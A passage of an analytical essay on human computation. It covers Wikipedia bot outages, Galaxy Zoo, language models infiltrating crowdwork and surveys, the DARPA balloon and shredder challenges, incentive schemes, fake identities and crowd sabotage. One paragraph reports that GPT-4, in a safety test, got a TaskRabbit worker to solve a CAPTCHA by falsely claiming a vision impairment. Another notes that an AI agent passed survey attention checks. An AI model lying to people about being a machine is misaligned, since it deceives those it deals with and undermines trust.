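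Nobody scheduled the outages at random, so something else could have slowed the reverts in one of those periods, but it would be quite a coincidence for that to happen in all four. The study is fairly good evidence that the rest of Wikipedia could do ClueBot NG's job of making sure articles eventually get fixed, but it was clearly worse at fixing them before many people saw the damage. With steady traffic, a bad edit that stays up twice as long reaches about twice as many readers. A definition of the step that leaves out the time limit would count ClueBot NG and the rest of Wikipedia as equal.

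The volunteers could take over partly because they had never stopped doing the work. Even when the bot was working, it left more than half of the vandalism to others, so some people always had the tools and the habit of looking for it. Fuller automation might have left nobody to step in. The Postal Service, which has few keyers left, would presumably find it much harder to replace its reading software with people for a week.

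*Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems* analyzes 4,473 quality problems in Wikipedia articles and finds that having more human contributors shortened the cleanup, while the number of bots editing an article had no effect. This does not contradict the outage result, because the study measures time from when someone detects a problem. It would therefore not capture ClueBot NG's advantage, which comes largely from detecting an edit within seconds. Repairing a badly sourced article also takes judgment and research, which a bot that restores old versions can't contribute.

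### The volunteers who trained their replacement

During the Wikipedia outages, people stood in for a program. On Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, a website where members of the public helped astronomers look for exploding stars, volunteers first took over work from professionals, and a program later took it over from them.

The images came from the Palomar Transient Factory, an automated sky survey in California. Its software subtracted an old picture of each patch of sky from a new one and flagged anything that had changed. About 99.99 percent of these detections were not real events. Simple automatic rules removed most of the false detections, but a typical full night still left around 200 candidates, and two to four members of the survey team took turns inspecting them every night.

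In *Galaxy Zoo Supernovae*, Smith, Lynn and colleagues (2010) gave this step to the public. Each volunteer saw the new image, the old one and the difference between them, and answered a short series of questions, such as whether the bright spot was round like a star. The website turned the answers into a score, averaged the scores from several volunteers and ranked the candidates for the astronomers. Between April and July 2010, more than 2,500 people classified nearly 14,000 candidates. They picked out 93 percent of the roughly 130 supernovae that the survey had confirmed by other means, with no false identifications. The supernovae they missed were among the faintest. The astronomers judged the volunteers' accuracy comparable to that of their own experienced scanners.

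Smith and colleagues said from the start that they ultimately aimed to make human scanners redundant, and that volunteers' answers could help train software to replace them. About two years later, in 2012, the astronomer Chris Lintott announced the project's retirement in *I, for one, welcome our new machine collaborators*, because a program trained on the volunteers' classifications could now outperform them. The announcement includes no accuracy figures.

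Lintott pointed out that the program was very good at images from one survey, but that another telescope, with its own quirks, might need a new training set just as large. He expected volunteers to do the work for the early months of each new survey and then hand over to the machine. In this arrangement, people and software are interchangeable only for a particular kind of input, and only after people have produced enough training examples. A later project, Supernova Hunters, kept volunteers and software working on the same candidates.

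The changeover seems to have gone smoothly for the astronomers. The rest of the project used almost nothing from the volunteers except their answers, so a program that gave better answers could replace them. Lintott acknowledged that the volunteers lost the enjoyment of searching, which the survey had no need to measure.

### The substitution myth

Many human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, think that such clean replacements are rare. They use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's function and leave the rest of the system as it was, only faster or more accurate. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), apply this criticism to lists like Fitts's. They argue that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills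 and routines, so a list of fixed strengths is out of date once anyone acts on it. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask how to make people and automation "get along together". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, blame the habit of seeing people as components, which they trace to a centuries-old analogy between humans and machines.

Wikipedia offers a good deal of evidence for this view, though it takes years to appear. Geiger (2017), in *Beyond opening up the black box*, draws on more than a decade as a Wikipedia editor and concludes that bots and tools transform human work there without eliminating it. Newcomers now have to learn how to deal with the software as well as the rules. At a Wikipedia conference in Hong Kong in August 2013, Geiger started an article on the keynote speaker's project at 9:43 a.m. By 9:47 another editor had used a semi-automatic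 tool to nominate it for deletion, and by 9:48 it had been deleted. Geiger complained on Twitter, and one of the many administrators in the audience restored the article at 9:51. A first-time contributor would have received much the same prewritten notice but would not have had an audience of administrators to appeal to.

Geiger also cites figures showing that fewer good newcomers stayed as the tools spread. Of the new editors who made good contributions between 2003 and 2006, 25 to 35 percent were still editing two months later. The figure was around 10 percent for 2007 to 2009 and 5 percent for 2010. By 2011, bots or people using semi-automatic tools had reverted at least some edits by about 40 percent of good newcomers. The number of highly active editors fell from more than 55,000 a month in 2007 to under 35,000 in 2012.

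These numbers don't isolate the effect of automation. Wikipedia also became much more popular and adopted more rules in those years, and the later newcomers may have been less committed. People also caused much of the damage by choosing to send standard warnings because it was quick. Still, the mechanism is plausible. When an experienced editor removed a clumsy edit by hand and explained why, the newcomer got a lesson and some human contact. According to Halfaker and Geiger, vandal fighters wrote most of the early tools and prized speed, so nobody had listed teaching newcomers as something the tools should do.

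The outage study could not have detected any of this, because the editors and their habits stayed the same over a few days or weeks and only the speed of reverting had time to change. Its findings are compatible with the idea of a substitution myth. People did replace the bot's reverts, but the way people and bots shared the reverting probably also changed who became an editor.

ClueBot NG's later history fits Dekker and Woods's argument in a different way. A Wikimedia analysis requested in *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2023) found that the bot made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day from 2010 to early 2013, but only 150 to 200 a day from late 2022 to mid-2023. The bot's maintainer replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had retrained its model or changed its thresholds. Limits on computing resources may explain some of the later fall. The analysts also wondered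 whether edits had improved, or whether newer filters now stopped vandals first. If the filters did, the bot's role shrank because of changes elsewhere, while the bot itself barely changed.

Dekker and Woods are less convincing when they propose to drop the question of who does what. Somebody still has to decide whether ClueBot NG may revert an edit without a person looking at it, and advice to build good team players doesn't help an engineer set the threshold. Widening the definition of the step may be more useful. ORES, the scoring service that Halfaker and Geiger describe, estimates whether an edit is damaging and, separately, whether the editor meant well, so a tool can treat a beginner's mistake differently from an insult. But that doesn't guarantee anyone will use the second score, and Halfaker and Geiger report that the often hostile processes from a decade earlier remained largely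 unchanged.

### Language models in the human step

Human computation relies on people doing the tasks that a program sends to them. That became doubtful once anyone could paste a question into a language model. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystroke data and a classifier that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and summarizing is easy to do with a language model. But Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found a similar rate among participants from the recruitment platform Prolific, 34 percent of whom said they had used such models to answer open-ended survey questions. The true share could be higher, since people may underreport this.

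A model may well write a better summary than a hurried worker does, but several workers who consult the same model can agree on the same mistake, which an agreement rule like reCAPTCHA's would accept as correct. Model-written answers are a more basic problem for researchers who want to know what people think, because the people are what they are measuring. The usual defenses are also weak. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to fill in surveys, and it passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks, the trick questions meant to expose careless or automated respondents.

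Other researchers openly replace people with software, and whether it works seems to depend heavily on how they use the output. For labeling texts, such as sorting tweets by topic, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found in 2023 that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowdworkers on average, at a small fraction of the cost. This would satisfy the input-and-output standard, but social scientists usually use labels to test hypotheses, and errors that lean in one direction can distort the result even when there are few of them. Baumann and colleagues (2025) redid 37 labeling tasks from published studies with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even with the best models, the labels led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three. Newer models will make fewer labeling errors, but researchers still have to check a sample against careful human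 labels to learn whether the remaining errors matter.

Simulated survey respondents have a similar problem. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from a large American election survey while playing the roles of people with given demographic traits. Its answers were close to the real ones on average, but they varied too little, and the relationships between traits and opinions often differed from those in the real data. The same prompt also gave different results three months later. The simulated answers might have been good enough for estimating a national average, but they would have misled someone studying why groups disagree.

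AI agents can now also give people the steps that software can't perform, a form of human computation in which a program decides what to ask for. In an early example, from safety tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the model messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, with the testers operating the website for it. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then supplied the answer.

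RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for errands and other physical tasks. People list their skills and location on the site. Evidence of real demand was thin in the first weeks. Press reports described far more people offering to work than agents looking to hire, and a *Wired* reporter who signed up found that much of the work available was publicity for AI start-ups. The division of labor is sensible, since an agent can plan an errand but can't carry a parcel. It also predates these agents, since a team of researchers used software in 2009 to recruit thousands of strangers to look for red balloons.

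## How did a crowd find ten balloons in under nine hours?

At 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 5, 2009, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, put up ten red weather balloons in public places across the continental United States. Each balloon was eight feet wide, visible from nearby roads, and accompanied by a DARPA attendant. The first team to submit all ten locations would win $40,000. DARPA held the contest, called the DARPA Network Challenge, to find out how quickly people could use the internet and social networks to solve a nationwide problem. DARPA (2010) quotes a senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images for the US government, who had called the problem "impossible".

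DARPA was prepared to put the balloons up again on a second day and to accept answers for up to a week. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in 8 hours, 52 minutes and 41 seconds.

The useful comparison is between the MIT team and its rivals, which also relied on people and software together, because software alone could not detect the balloons and a group of friends could not search the country in a day. DARPA counted at least 50 serious teams.

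### Paying for introductions

The MIT team heard about the contest only a few days beforehand and started with four people. It offered to share the prize money if it won, setting aside $4,000 for each balloon. Tang, Cebrian and colleagues (2011), in *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, explain the offer with an example. Alice joins the team and gets a personal link to its website. She emails the link to Bob, who signs up through it and posts his own link on Facebook. Carol signs up through Bob's link and posts hers on Twitter. Dave signs up through Carol's link and is the first to report one of the balloons. If the team wins, it pays Dave $2,000, Carol $1,000 for recruiting him, Bob $500 and Alice $250, and gives the remaining $250 to charity.

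This is a recursive incentive, because one rule covers every step: whenever someone receives money, the person who invited them receives half as much. If the chain from the first member to the finder has n people, the payments add up to

total = 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + … = 4,000 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

The four people in the example get $3,750 in total. Each extra person gets half of what is left, so the total approaches $4,000 but never reaches it. A chain of 14 people would leave 24 cents. The team could therefore make the offer to any number of strangers without promising more than the prize.

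The simplest alternative, paying each finder the full $4,000, would have made every new searcher a potential competitor. Suppose that, if the team wins, Carol has a 2 percent chance of being the first to report a balloon. Her expected reward under the flat prize is then $80. If she invites Dave, who lives next door and is just as likely to spot the same balloon first, it falls to $40. If Dave lives a thousand miles away, it stays at $80. Her only gain from inviting him is that one more searcher slightly improves the team's chance of winning.

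With the recursive incentive, Carol's expected reward starts at $40. If the distant Dave also has a 2 percent chance of finding a balloon, inviting him adds $20, since she gets $1,000 if he finds one. Inviting her neighbor would still lower her expected reward, to $30, because in half of the cases where she would have earned $2,000, she would earn $1,000 instead. So Carol gains by recruiting a friend who is more likely to report a balloon she would have missed than one she would have reported. With ten balloons spread over the whole country, that is true of almost any friend outside her own area.

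The data fit this reasoning fairly well. *Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Pan and colleagues, 2011), the winning team's own analysis, found that members recruited people farther away than predicted by a model in which friendships become less likely with distance. The researchers suggest that members may have tried harder to reach distant friends because they expected to earn more by spreading the word more widely. People outside the United States could also earn money through an American they knew, and about a third of the tweets spreading word of the team came from abroad.

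### Fake identities

The scheme has a flaw, which Pickard and colleagues acknowledge. Dave can sign up, use his own link to invite a made-up second identity, and report the balloon under that name. The second identity gets $2,000 as the finder and the first gets $1,000 as its recruiter.

| Recipient | Dave reports honestly | Dave uses one fake identity |
|---|---|---|
| Dave | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Carol | $1,000 | $500 |
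| Bob | $500 | $250 |
| Alice | $250 | $125 |
| Charity | $250 | $125 |

The team pays no more than before, so the extra $1,000 comes from the charity and from the people who brought Dave in. With two fake identities he would collect $3,500. Carol can use a fake identity too, by inviting a second account of her own and recruiting Dave through it, which gives her $1,500 instead of $1,000. If many people did this, honest recruiters would have much less reason to recruit.

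Pickard and colleagues found no successful case in their data. They think the contest may have been too short for people to notice the opportunity, and anyone who wanted to be paid had to supply a social security number. A scheme that ran for months would lack the first protection, and one that paid anonymously would lack the second.

Economists and computer scientists call such fake identities Sybils, and several have designed payments that resist them. *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) deals mainly with the digital currency Bitcoin, where the operator of a computer that receives a transaction with a fee attached has a reason not to pass it on. The paper's scheme sets a maximum chain length and pays nobody if the chain is longer. Every recruiter in the chain gets the same small amount. The winner gets the main prize, plus that small amount for their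 own place in the chain and for each unused place after it.

Suppose the prize is $1,000, the small amount is $100 and the maximum length is five. A winner in third place gets $1,300. If the winner inserts a fake identity, the winning report comes from fourth place and earns $1,200, while the fake identity earns $100, so the total is unchanged. A recruiter who inserts a fake identity collects an extra $100 if someone further down wins, but the fake identity uses up a place, so the recruiter's branch can reach one generation fewer. When everyone can invite several others, the last generation is most of the branch, so with enough people competing, the loss outweighs the gain. Babaioff and colleagues also proved that once the network is at least three levels deep, no scheme can make spreading the word without fake identities the best choice regardless of what everyone else does.

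Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks*, propose a scheme that pays most of the money to the finder and the finder's direct recruiter, and only a minimum to everyone above them. At most one of a person's identities can be the direct recruiter, and rewards shrink as the chain gets longer, so adding a fake identity lowers its owner's rate. This protection holds only on average, and Chen and colleagues concede that it fails if participants already know how the search will turn out. Someone who saw a balloon before signing up would nearly know that. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) raises the same objection and looks for a stronger guarantee. Later work includes schemes that also resist collusion between real people, as in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* (2023).

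### How large was the crowd, and did it find the balloons?

Sources disagree about how many people joined. Pickard and colleagues report almost 4,400 recruits in the 36 hours or so before the balloons went up, Tang and colleagues report more than 5,000 members, and DARPA reports almost 5,400 in about 36 hours. The 4,400 excludes people who joined on the day itself, which probably accounts for part of the gap. That can't explain DARPA's figure, which also covers about 36 hours, but DARPA generally relied on the teams' own estimates of their size. The 4,400 comes from the published analysis of the sign-up records, so it seems the safest number for the period before the launch.

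Not counting the MIT team itself, its recruits formed 845 separate trees of invitations. The largest had 602 people and the deepest had 14 levels. (Tang and colleagues give a depth of up to 15, possibly because they count the team as a level.) The average member brought in 0.8 others, so the trees averaged about five people each. A rate of 0.8 is modest, but an earlier campaign that rewarded people for recommending a newsletter averaged 0.26.

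It is harder to say how much the trees contributed to the win. *The limits of social mobilization* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013) attributes five of the ten balloon reports to people who belonged to no recruitment tree. The team's website had about 100,000 visitors, but only 4,400 signed up. CNN Headline News interviewed the team on the day, and DARPA thinks that this coverage and the MIT name helped make the team one of the preferred places to send a sighting. Many people may have seen a balloon, searched the web and found MIT. The $2,000 still gave them a reason to report, and the invitations may have created some of the publicity, but the chain of payments directly accounts for at most about half of the balloons.

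Pickard and colleagues argue that the incentive mattered more than the MIT name or the media. They note that tweets about the team fell after the contest, when news coverage of its victory peaked. This is weak evidence, because nobody could earn anything by recruiting once the contest was over, and the number of tweets doesn't show where the balloon reports came from.

### Separating real balloons from fake ones

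The MIT team received more than 200 reported sightings, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. Some of the false reports came from people who mistook other red balloons for DARPA's. Rival teams sent others deliberately, and well-meaning people repeated them. In Royal Oak, Michigan, somebody put up a decoy balloon with a fake DARPA official.

The team had no time to build a program that could judge reports, and no network of trusted people to send out and look. Its members read the reports themselves and used three kinds of clue:

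- **Wording.** Several people who had seen the same balloon described its position differently, by address, crossroads or a nearby landmark. Several reports with exactly the same location usually came from someone trying to mislead.
- **Internet addresses.** The address of a computer gives a rough idea of where it is. One report of a balloon in Florida came from the Los Angeles area.
- **Photographs.** DARPA had not announced that each balloon would have a banner and an attendant, so faked pictures usually lacked them.

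The clue about wording complicates the kind of vote counting that reCAPTCHA used, because a saboteur can submit any number of matching reports. For the balloons, agreement about the place counted in favor of a report, but identical wording counted against it. This check depended on saboteurs being careless, since anyone who knew about it could have varied the wording. A language model could now write a hundred different descriptions of a false location in seconds.

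The team could also check a location by submitting it to DARPA's website, which showed whether it was correct. Most searches lack this advantage, and rescuers looking for a missing person would have to send someone to check a reported sighting.

Software carried messages and kept records, while people did nearly everything that required looking or judging:

| Step | What people did | What software did |
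|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Decided whom to invite, and sent or posted the link | Gave each member a personal link, carried the messages and recorded who had joined through whom |
| Searching | Looked for balloons | Nothing |
| Reporting | Described the location, sometimes with a photograph | Received the report and the sender's internet address |
| Checking | Compared the reports, examined the photographs and decided which to believe | Traced the internet address to an approximate place |
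| Submitting | Chose which locations to enter | DARPA's website marked each one right or wrong |

The division of labor resembles Licklider's in that the machine did the clerical work, but the records mattered more than clerical work usually does. Nobody in Alice's chain needed to know the whole chain, and Alice never had to hear of Dave. The promise to pay her was believable because the website recorded the links.

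### What the other teams can tell us

The runner-up, a team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, found nine balloons. DARPA's final standings list its time as six and a half minutes after MIT's. The team had launched its website three weeks before the contest and recruited about 1,400 people. It offered them no money and promised the whole prize to the American Red Cross. Georgia Tech says the team spent $200 in total. To check a sighting, members talked to the person who had reported it, or phoned nearby businesses and asked someone to look. They never talked to anyone who turned out to be lying, perhaps because people who made false reports avoided phone calls. The team had no record of anyone reporting the tenth balloon, in Katy, Texas.

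The iSchools team, drawn from five universities, came tenth with six balloons. It had asked students, staff and alumni to look out for balloons, but only a handful took part on the day, and they found one. The rest came mostly from public posts on Twitter and rival teams' websites. One rival accidentally revealed a balloon in Scottsdale, Arizona, then tried to make it appear to be in another state. The iSchools analysts worked out who had posted the original message and roughly where that person lived, then matched the balloon photograph to pictures of a nearby park. They also phoned friends and colleagues and asked them to check doubtful sites in person. This was a different kind of hybrid, in which the people who saw the balloons did not know they were helping.

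The MIT and Georgia Tech teams differed in their incentives, when they started, how they checked reports, and how much news coverage they got and when. Their results therefore don't establish that money works better than charity, or that either works better than nothing. Each team competed once, and the top two were a single balloon apart. If a driver in Katy had happened to call the Georgia Tech team in Atlanta, the two teams could have tied at ten. DARPA interviewed 53 participants afterwards and listed 14 factors that affected the results, including name recognition, search engine ranking and trades with other teams. Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was not designed as an experiment and that this limits what comparisons can show.

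The stronger evidence for the recursive incentive is that the MIT team attracted about three times as many members in a few days as Georgia Tech had in three weeks. But George Hotz, a hacker already famous for unlocking the iPhone, announced his effort on Twitter an hour before the start and still ended up with eight balloons, four from his followers and four from trades with other teams. By the end of the day, anyone could have found five locations on Twitter alone. Several different combinations of people and software would probably have located most of the balloons within a day, and the incentive may have helped most with the last few.

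### Would it work again?

One way to separate luck from method is to run the search many times, which is hardly practical with real balloons. Rutherford and colleagues ran it 500 times on a computer, using the actual balloon locations and a map of the US population in squares of one kilometer. Their simulation started from people at MIT and repeated the same steps:

1. A new recruit reports any balloon within two kilometers.
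2. The recruit invites others, fewer than one on average but occasionally very many. Most friends live nearby, but some could be anywhere in the country.
3. The recruit also tells 400 friends who watch for balloons but invite nobody.
4. Each person who will go on to invite others waits before acting, for a day and a half on average and sometimes far longer.

The simulated teams found all ten balloons 89 percent of the time, and successful searches took a median of 2.3 days from the first invitation, close to the real team's two days. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the win was not a fluke and didn't require mass media, but that it was near the limit of what this kind of recruitment can do, because everything had to go well at once. Searches often took much longer, and balloons in thinly populated places were harder to find.

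This result depends heavily on the assumption of 400 silent watchers per recruit. Rutherford and colleagues took that number from the most active Facebook users and describe it as an upper limit. With 4,400 recruits, it would mean up to 1.8 million people watching for balloons. The real team could have had more watchers than its 100,000 website visitors, since people also heard about the balloons from friends and on television, but nobody counted them. The simulation needed at least 200 watchers per recruit to succeed reasonably often. The 89 percent chance of success therefore rests on very favorable assumptions, and a team planning a real search shouldn't count on it.

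The Tag Challenge, which the US State Department sponsored, tested the method again on March 31, 2012. Five actors playing thieves walked around Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington for 12 hours. Teams got one mug shot of each at 8 a.m. local time and had to find and photograph them. The winning team, which included some of the MIT balloon team and used the recursive incentive again, found three of the five, although no member lived in any of the cities. That is impressive, since a moving person is harder to spot than an eight-foot balloon, but the method still failed to find two of the actors.

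*Targeted Social Mobilization in a Global Manhunt* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2013) used the contest to study whether people in a hurry choose carefully whom to alert or just tell everyone. It compared the locations of Twitter users whom people addressed by name with a model of where messages would go if nobody targeted them. The paper estimates that about one message in three was targeted during the most urgent period, and the share of tweets addressed to particular people rose as the day of the contest approached. People, not the software, contributed this selective forwarding, which depends on knowing, for example, which friend has a cousin in Bratislava.

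The recursive incentive has worked less well when the goal was harder to describe than a red balloon. Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, tried it at MIT's Climate CoLab, a website where anyone can propose ways to deal with climate change. They offered $1,000 to whoever had invited the winner of the $10,000 grand prize, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. More than 36,000 people clicked on a link to the offer, but only 351 became new members. Only 42 of those came through another new member, so the long recruitment chains the scheme was meant to create barely formed.

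Still, the few who came were unusually active. About 16 percent of the 351 helped write a proposal, compared with 1.6 percent of other members. One of the 42 indirect recruits won the grand prize in 2014, but only five of them wrote anything, so the win may have been luck. People who follow a link about a contest are also more likely than most to enter it, regardless of the payments.

*Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) lists ten such challenges, several of which failed or only partly succeeded. The most common lessons concerned false information, sabotage and the need for publicity in the mass media. That need for publicity somewhat qualifies the simulation's finding that a team can do without it. During the Tag Challenge, attackers sabotaged the winning team's platform and impersonated the team on social media. The team overcame this, as the MIT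 team had overcome false reports. But in DARPA's 2011 Shredder Challenge, a contest to reassemble shredded documents, sabotage helped to defeat a crowd led by a member of the MIT balloon team.

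## Why did an open crowd fail at reassembling shredded documents?

DARPA announced the Shredder Challenge in late October 2011. Troops sometimes seize the remains of destroyed documents in war zones, and DARPA wanted to know how quickly anyone could make them readable, and how vulnerable shredded American secrets were. It put five handwritten documents through commercial shredders and posted pictures of the pieces online, from 227 pieces in the first puzzle to more than 6,000 in the last. Teams scored by answering questions about the documents' contents. For the third puzzle, they had to identify a location, and the reassembled document showed map coordinates and a drawing of Cuba. According to DARPA (2013), the puzzles were worth 2, 4, 8, 12 and 24 points, and the prize was $1,000 a point, for a maximum of $50,000.

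Almost 9,000 teams registered, but DARPA counts only 125 that solved puzzles, and the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* counts 69 that answered at least one question. Many of the early solutions came from jigsaw enthusiasts working by hand, according to Federal News Network's *San Francisco team solves DARPA's shredder challenge*, but that approach failed on the harder puzzles. With 6,000 pieces, there are about 36 million ways to place one piece beside another, even if every piece is right side up, and a person judging one pair per second would need 10,000 hours to check them all.

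Software can compare 36 million pairs of pieces, but it is bad at identifying which ones match. The pieces all had much the same shape, so their outlines were little help. The shredders sometimes tore the paper through its thickness. Programs treated the torn part as blank paper, but a person could see that it was a tear. Nearly blank pieces are also a problem because they appear to match almost everything.

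### Software that suggests and people who check

The winning team, "All Your Shreds Are Belong to U.S.", had about eight members, led by Otávio Good, a software developer. As Good explained in KALW's *Big Cash Prize For Untangling Shredded Paper* (2011), a member clicked on a piece, the program recommended its top matches, and the member placed the right one. Members worked online, outside working hours, while the programmers kept changing the matching code. A scoring system showed the programmers whether each change had helped, and Good says the recommendations became about ten times more efficient within a few hours. The team expected to spend hundreds of hours choosing matches, so the programmers also worked to make each click take effect in about a tenth of a second.

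The team solved all five puzzles in 33 days, which no other team managed. DARPA (2011) puts the labor at nearly 600 hours, including the programming, or about 75 hours each for eight people.

Those 600 hours are a poor guide to how long the method would take elsewhere, because the team tailored its code to each puzzle and never built a general tool. The team was also lucky that the documents had apparently gone through a photocopier that prints a faint, repeating pattern of yellow dots, which helps the authorities trace counterfeit money. Once the team noticed the dots, it could use them to work out how the pieces fitted together. Good said the dots helped tremendously, but that the team was pretty much in the lead before it found them.

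This division of labor was common among the leading teams, though. *The Deshredder*, by Butler, Chakraborty and Ramakrishan, describes the methods of five of the top six. The teams in first, second, third and fifth place all used software to compare pieces and people to assemble them, and the second-placed team had only two members. The sixth-placed team, from the University of California, San Diego, had people match pieces without help from algorithms.

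A ranking like this can't show that the division of labor caused the success, but an experiment on one step gives some support to that explanation. Zhang, Lai and Bächer (2012), in *Hallucination*, took pieces from the first puzzle and asked crowdworkers to draw the ink they expected just to the right of each one, such as the rest of a letter T. A program then ranked the other pieces by how well they fitted the drawings. With the drawings, a person would have to check up to 27 percent fewer candidates to find the matching piece than with a program working alone, and up to 54 percent fewer than in random order.

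Measured by the number of candidates, this is synergy. The test was fairly easy, however, because the researchers had thrown out pieces with very little ink and turned the rest the right way up, and because a person searching at random is a weak baseline. The count also leaves out the time workers spent on five drawings for every piece.

### A board that anyone could change

Manuel Cebrian, who led the San Diego team, had been on the MIT team that won the balloon contest. He reused its recursive incentive, starting from $1 for whoever made a correct join. UC San Diego's *$50,000 to Solve the Most Complicated Puzzle* (2011) also describes a plan to run the crowd's partial solutions through computer vision, in a continuous loop between people and machine. Judging by Butler and colleagues' comparison, the volunteers never got the computer vision. Anyone who joined could move any piece on a shared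 virtual board, and the software recorded every move.

The team started two weeks late but solved the first three puzzles in four days, which put it among the top three. It eventually had about 3,500 volunteers, 2,106 of whom moved at least one piece.

Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues (2014) studied how the volunteers worked in *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving*. Cebrian was one of the researchers, so the team was partly studying its own defeat, but the analysis rests on a log of some 290,000 moves. Half of the progress on any puzzle came from at most 10 percent of the users, and on the third and fourth puzzles from close to 5 percent. The third puzzle drew about twice as many users as the second, but the number who made correct joins hardly changed. About three-quarters of the users of one puzzle typically did not return for the next. The crowd therefore seems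 to have served mainly to find a few people who were good at the task and willing to stay, and the team had to keep recruiting to replace those who left. In that respect, the crowd of 3,500 was more like the eight-person winning team than its size suggests.

The volunteers often broke correct joins while trying out pieces. On the third puzzle, they restored 79 percent of the broken joins within two minutes, 86 percent within ten minutes and 94 percent within an hour. Many repairs took only seconds. Some of those were probably one person lifting a piece and putting it back, so the figures may overstate how well the crowd corrected other people's mistakes. They also don't cover wrong joins that nobody noticed. But the volunteers finished the puzzle, so they must have found most of the errors that mattered.

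### Two people against several hundred

The attacks began about two days into the fourth puzzle, on the night that DARPA's public leaderboard first showed how well the team was doing. An attacker scattered the largest finished cluster across the board. When volunteers began to repair it, the attacker switched to piling pieces on top of one another, so that people had to unstack them before they could even start looking for matches. Stefanovitch and colleagues compare the work of building with the work of destroying, and do the same for a smaller attack that the organizers missed at the time:

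| What happened | People | Moves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers build up the fourth puzzle | 342 | 39,299 | 38 hours |
| First attack destroys nearly all of it | 1 | 416 | 55 minutes |
| Smaller attack breaks 88 correct joins | 1 | 190 | 133 seconds |
| Volunteers restore 86 of them | 16 | 628 | 199 seconds |

The eighteen volunteers active during the first attack made 473 moves, more than the attacker did, but still lost all their progress. Making a correct join means finding the right piece among thousands, while breaking one requires no knowledge. Even in the smaller attack, where the crowd recovered, repairing the damage took about eight times as much labor as causing it.

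The team took the site offline for 12 hours, restored a saved copy of the board, and banned the attacker's accounts and internet addresses. The attacker returned with new ones. After the largest attack, the site was down for another eight hours while the team restored the board again. In Nautilus' *How Crowdsourcing Turned On Me* (2014), Iyad Rahwan, another of the researchers, says that each time the team blocked one trick, the attacker found another.

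Attackers were also hard to identify. About half of the users active during the attacks made many moves in a short time, and most of these users were honest volunteers hurrying to undo the damage. An automatic rule that removed users for making too many moves too quickly would have excluded some of the best defenders.

In an anonymous email, the saboteur claimed to belong to a competing team, called crowdsourcing "basically cheating" and said that people from the online forum 4chan had joined in. The researchers found a burst of users who arrived and left around the right time, but no conclusive evidence that they did harm. The known attacks in the log came from eight logins and probably two people. Good denied that the winning team was involved. An engineer from a much lower-placed team later admitted to a journalist that he had carried out the attacks with a friend. His most effective tool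 was a feature that let a user pick up many pieces at once, which the San Diego team had added to help honest players.

### The damage that backups could not undo

The team lost some time to the two restorations but little of its finished work. Stefanovitch and colleagues argue that the lasting harm was to participation, and report that activity fell by an order of magnitude. Cebrian said in UC San Diego's account of the contest that "people just panicked". About as many people worked on the fourth puzzle after the attacks as before, but over 14 days instead of a day and a half. Nearly all the earlier volunteers came back at least once, and no new ones joined. After a setback, the crowd took roughly ten times as long to recover.

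Loss of confidence is a reasonable explanation for the drop in participation, but it can't be separated from several others using the log. The site had been offline for most of a day in total. The team had introduced a reputation system that limited what new users could do, which would have reduced participation even if nobody had panicked. American Thanksgiving fell in the same week, and by then a rival had a long lead. The team's defenses probably caused some of the drop. For the last puzzle, the team let in only some of its 20 best performers, so the open project ended with a group not much larger than the winning team.

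### What redundancy can correct

With hundreds of people watching the same board, the San Diego team had plenty of redundancy, and it worked well against ordinary mistakes because those were scattered. When one volunteer knocked a piece out of place, the others were not making the same mistake at the same moment, and any of them could put it back. The attackers' moves all pushed in one direction, went for the most valuable part of the board and changed whenever the crowd adapted. More volunteers would have made repairs faster, but each destructive move would still have cost several moves to undo. (Honest people who tend to be wrong on the same cases weaken redundancy too, a problem known as error correlation.)

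The board gave every user the same power over finished work, so outnumbering the attackers didn't help. Wikipedia is about as open, but restoring an article there usually takes less effort than vandalizing it. The San Diego volunteers had to repair the board piece by piece, and only the organizers could restore a saved copy. Letting trusted volunteers lock finished clusters or reverse one user's moves might have helped, although attackers might then have tried to become trusted volunteers.

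The winning team avoided the problem by not admitting outsiders. Its checks also combined human and software judgment. A person immediately spots the mistake when a program proposes a blank piece for every gap, and a program easily handles the large number of pairs, which is the main difficulty for people. These checks would not protect a team from a dishonest member, but that is a reasonable risk for eight people who know one another.

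### Would the crowd have won otherwise?

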